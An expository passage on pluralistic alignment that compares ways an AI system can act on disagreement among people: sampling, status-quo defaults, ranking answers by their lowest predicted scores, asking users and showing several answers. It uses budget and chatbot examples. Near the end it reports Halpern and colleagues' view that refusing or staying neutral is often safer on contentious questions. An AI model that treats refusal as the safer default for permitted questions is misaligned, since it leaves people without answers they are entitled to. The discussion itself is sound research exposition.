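The forms that are easiest to learn from existing data are also the hardest for an individual to contest, because they pool everybody's votes. Keeping a record of who gave which answer would make them easier to contest, but it would require protecting people's privacy.

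### From a representation to an action

A system can carry out only one plan, whatever it stores. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that representing a disagreement doesn't determine what to do about it. There are four main ways to act without first merging the values into one function.

Sampling picks a member of the ensemble at random, in proportion to its weight, and follows it. For the 20 annotators, this gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Over many requests the answers are as varied as the people, which suits stories and pictures. Sampling is less suitable for a shared budget. Ana and Ben would get X or Z with equal probability, which is worse than Y for Ben and no better for Ana. Sampling is also dangerous when some answers could do serious harm. If a member with 1 per cent of the weight would explain how to make a poison, about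 10,000 of every million requests for that explanation would receive it.

A cautious default avoids that risk. The system can keep the status quo unless a change scores higher on every utility function in the set. If the default is to let the budget lapse, which is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, they both prefer Y, and no other plan can then replace it. But if X is already in place, no plan can replace X either, so whoever sets the default decides the outcome.

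Ranking answers by their lowest predicted scores doesn't depend on a status quo, but it protects a minority only if the data show how badly an answer would affect them. In the college example, suppose a fifth of the pupils need to hear about the grant. The votes are four to one against mentioning it, but they don't show that the pupils who need it have much more to lose.

The chatbot could resolve the conflict in that case by asking each pupil whether they want information about financial aid, because the pupils don't all need the same answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest something similar for ensembles, in which the system picks the member that best matches a preference the user has stated. Asking works when the consequences fall mainly on the person who answers. It also lets Maya choose for herself between law and philosophy. But a self-driving car has no time to ask, and a system that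 always gives people what they say they want may reinforce their existing views.

Showing several answers works for advice, where a reader can weigh them herself. The chatbot could mention the grant in one sentence, with little inconvenience to people who don't need it. Somebody still has to decide which views belong on the list, and any safety rule removes some of them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* says researchers should report what they exclude, who chose the exclusions, and whether these silence some groups more than others. For very contentious questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though they warn that seemingly neutral wording can hide a bias.

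Ana and Ben name different plans when asked separately, and showing them all three plans still leaves them to choose, so neither method settles their budget. If they can't agree and the system has to decide, it must toss a coin, keep to a default, or apply a rule such as a weighted sum or the Nash product. If it picks Y, Ben should be able to find out which weights or disagreement point led to that choice, and what would have made it pick Z instead.
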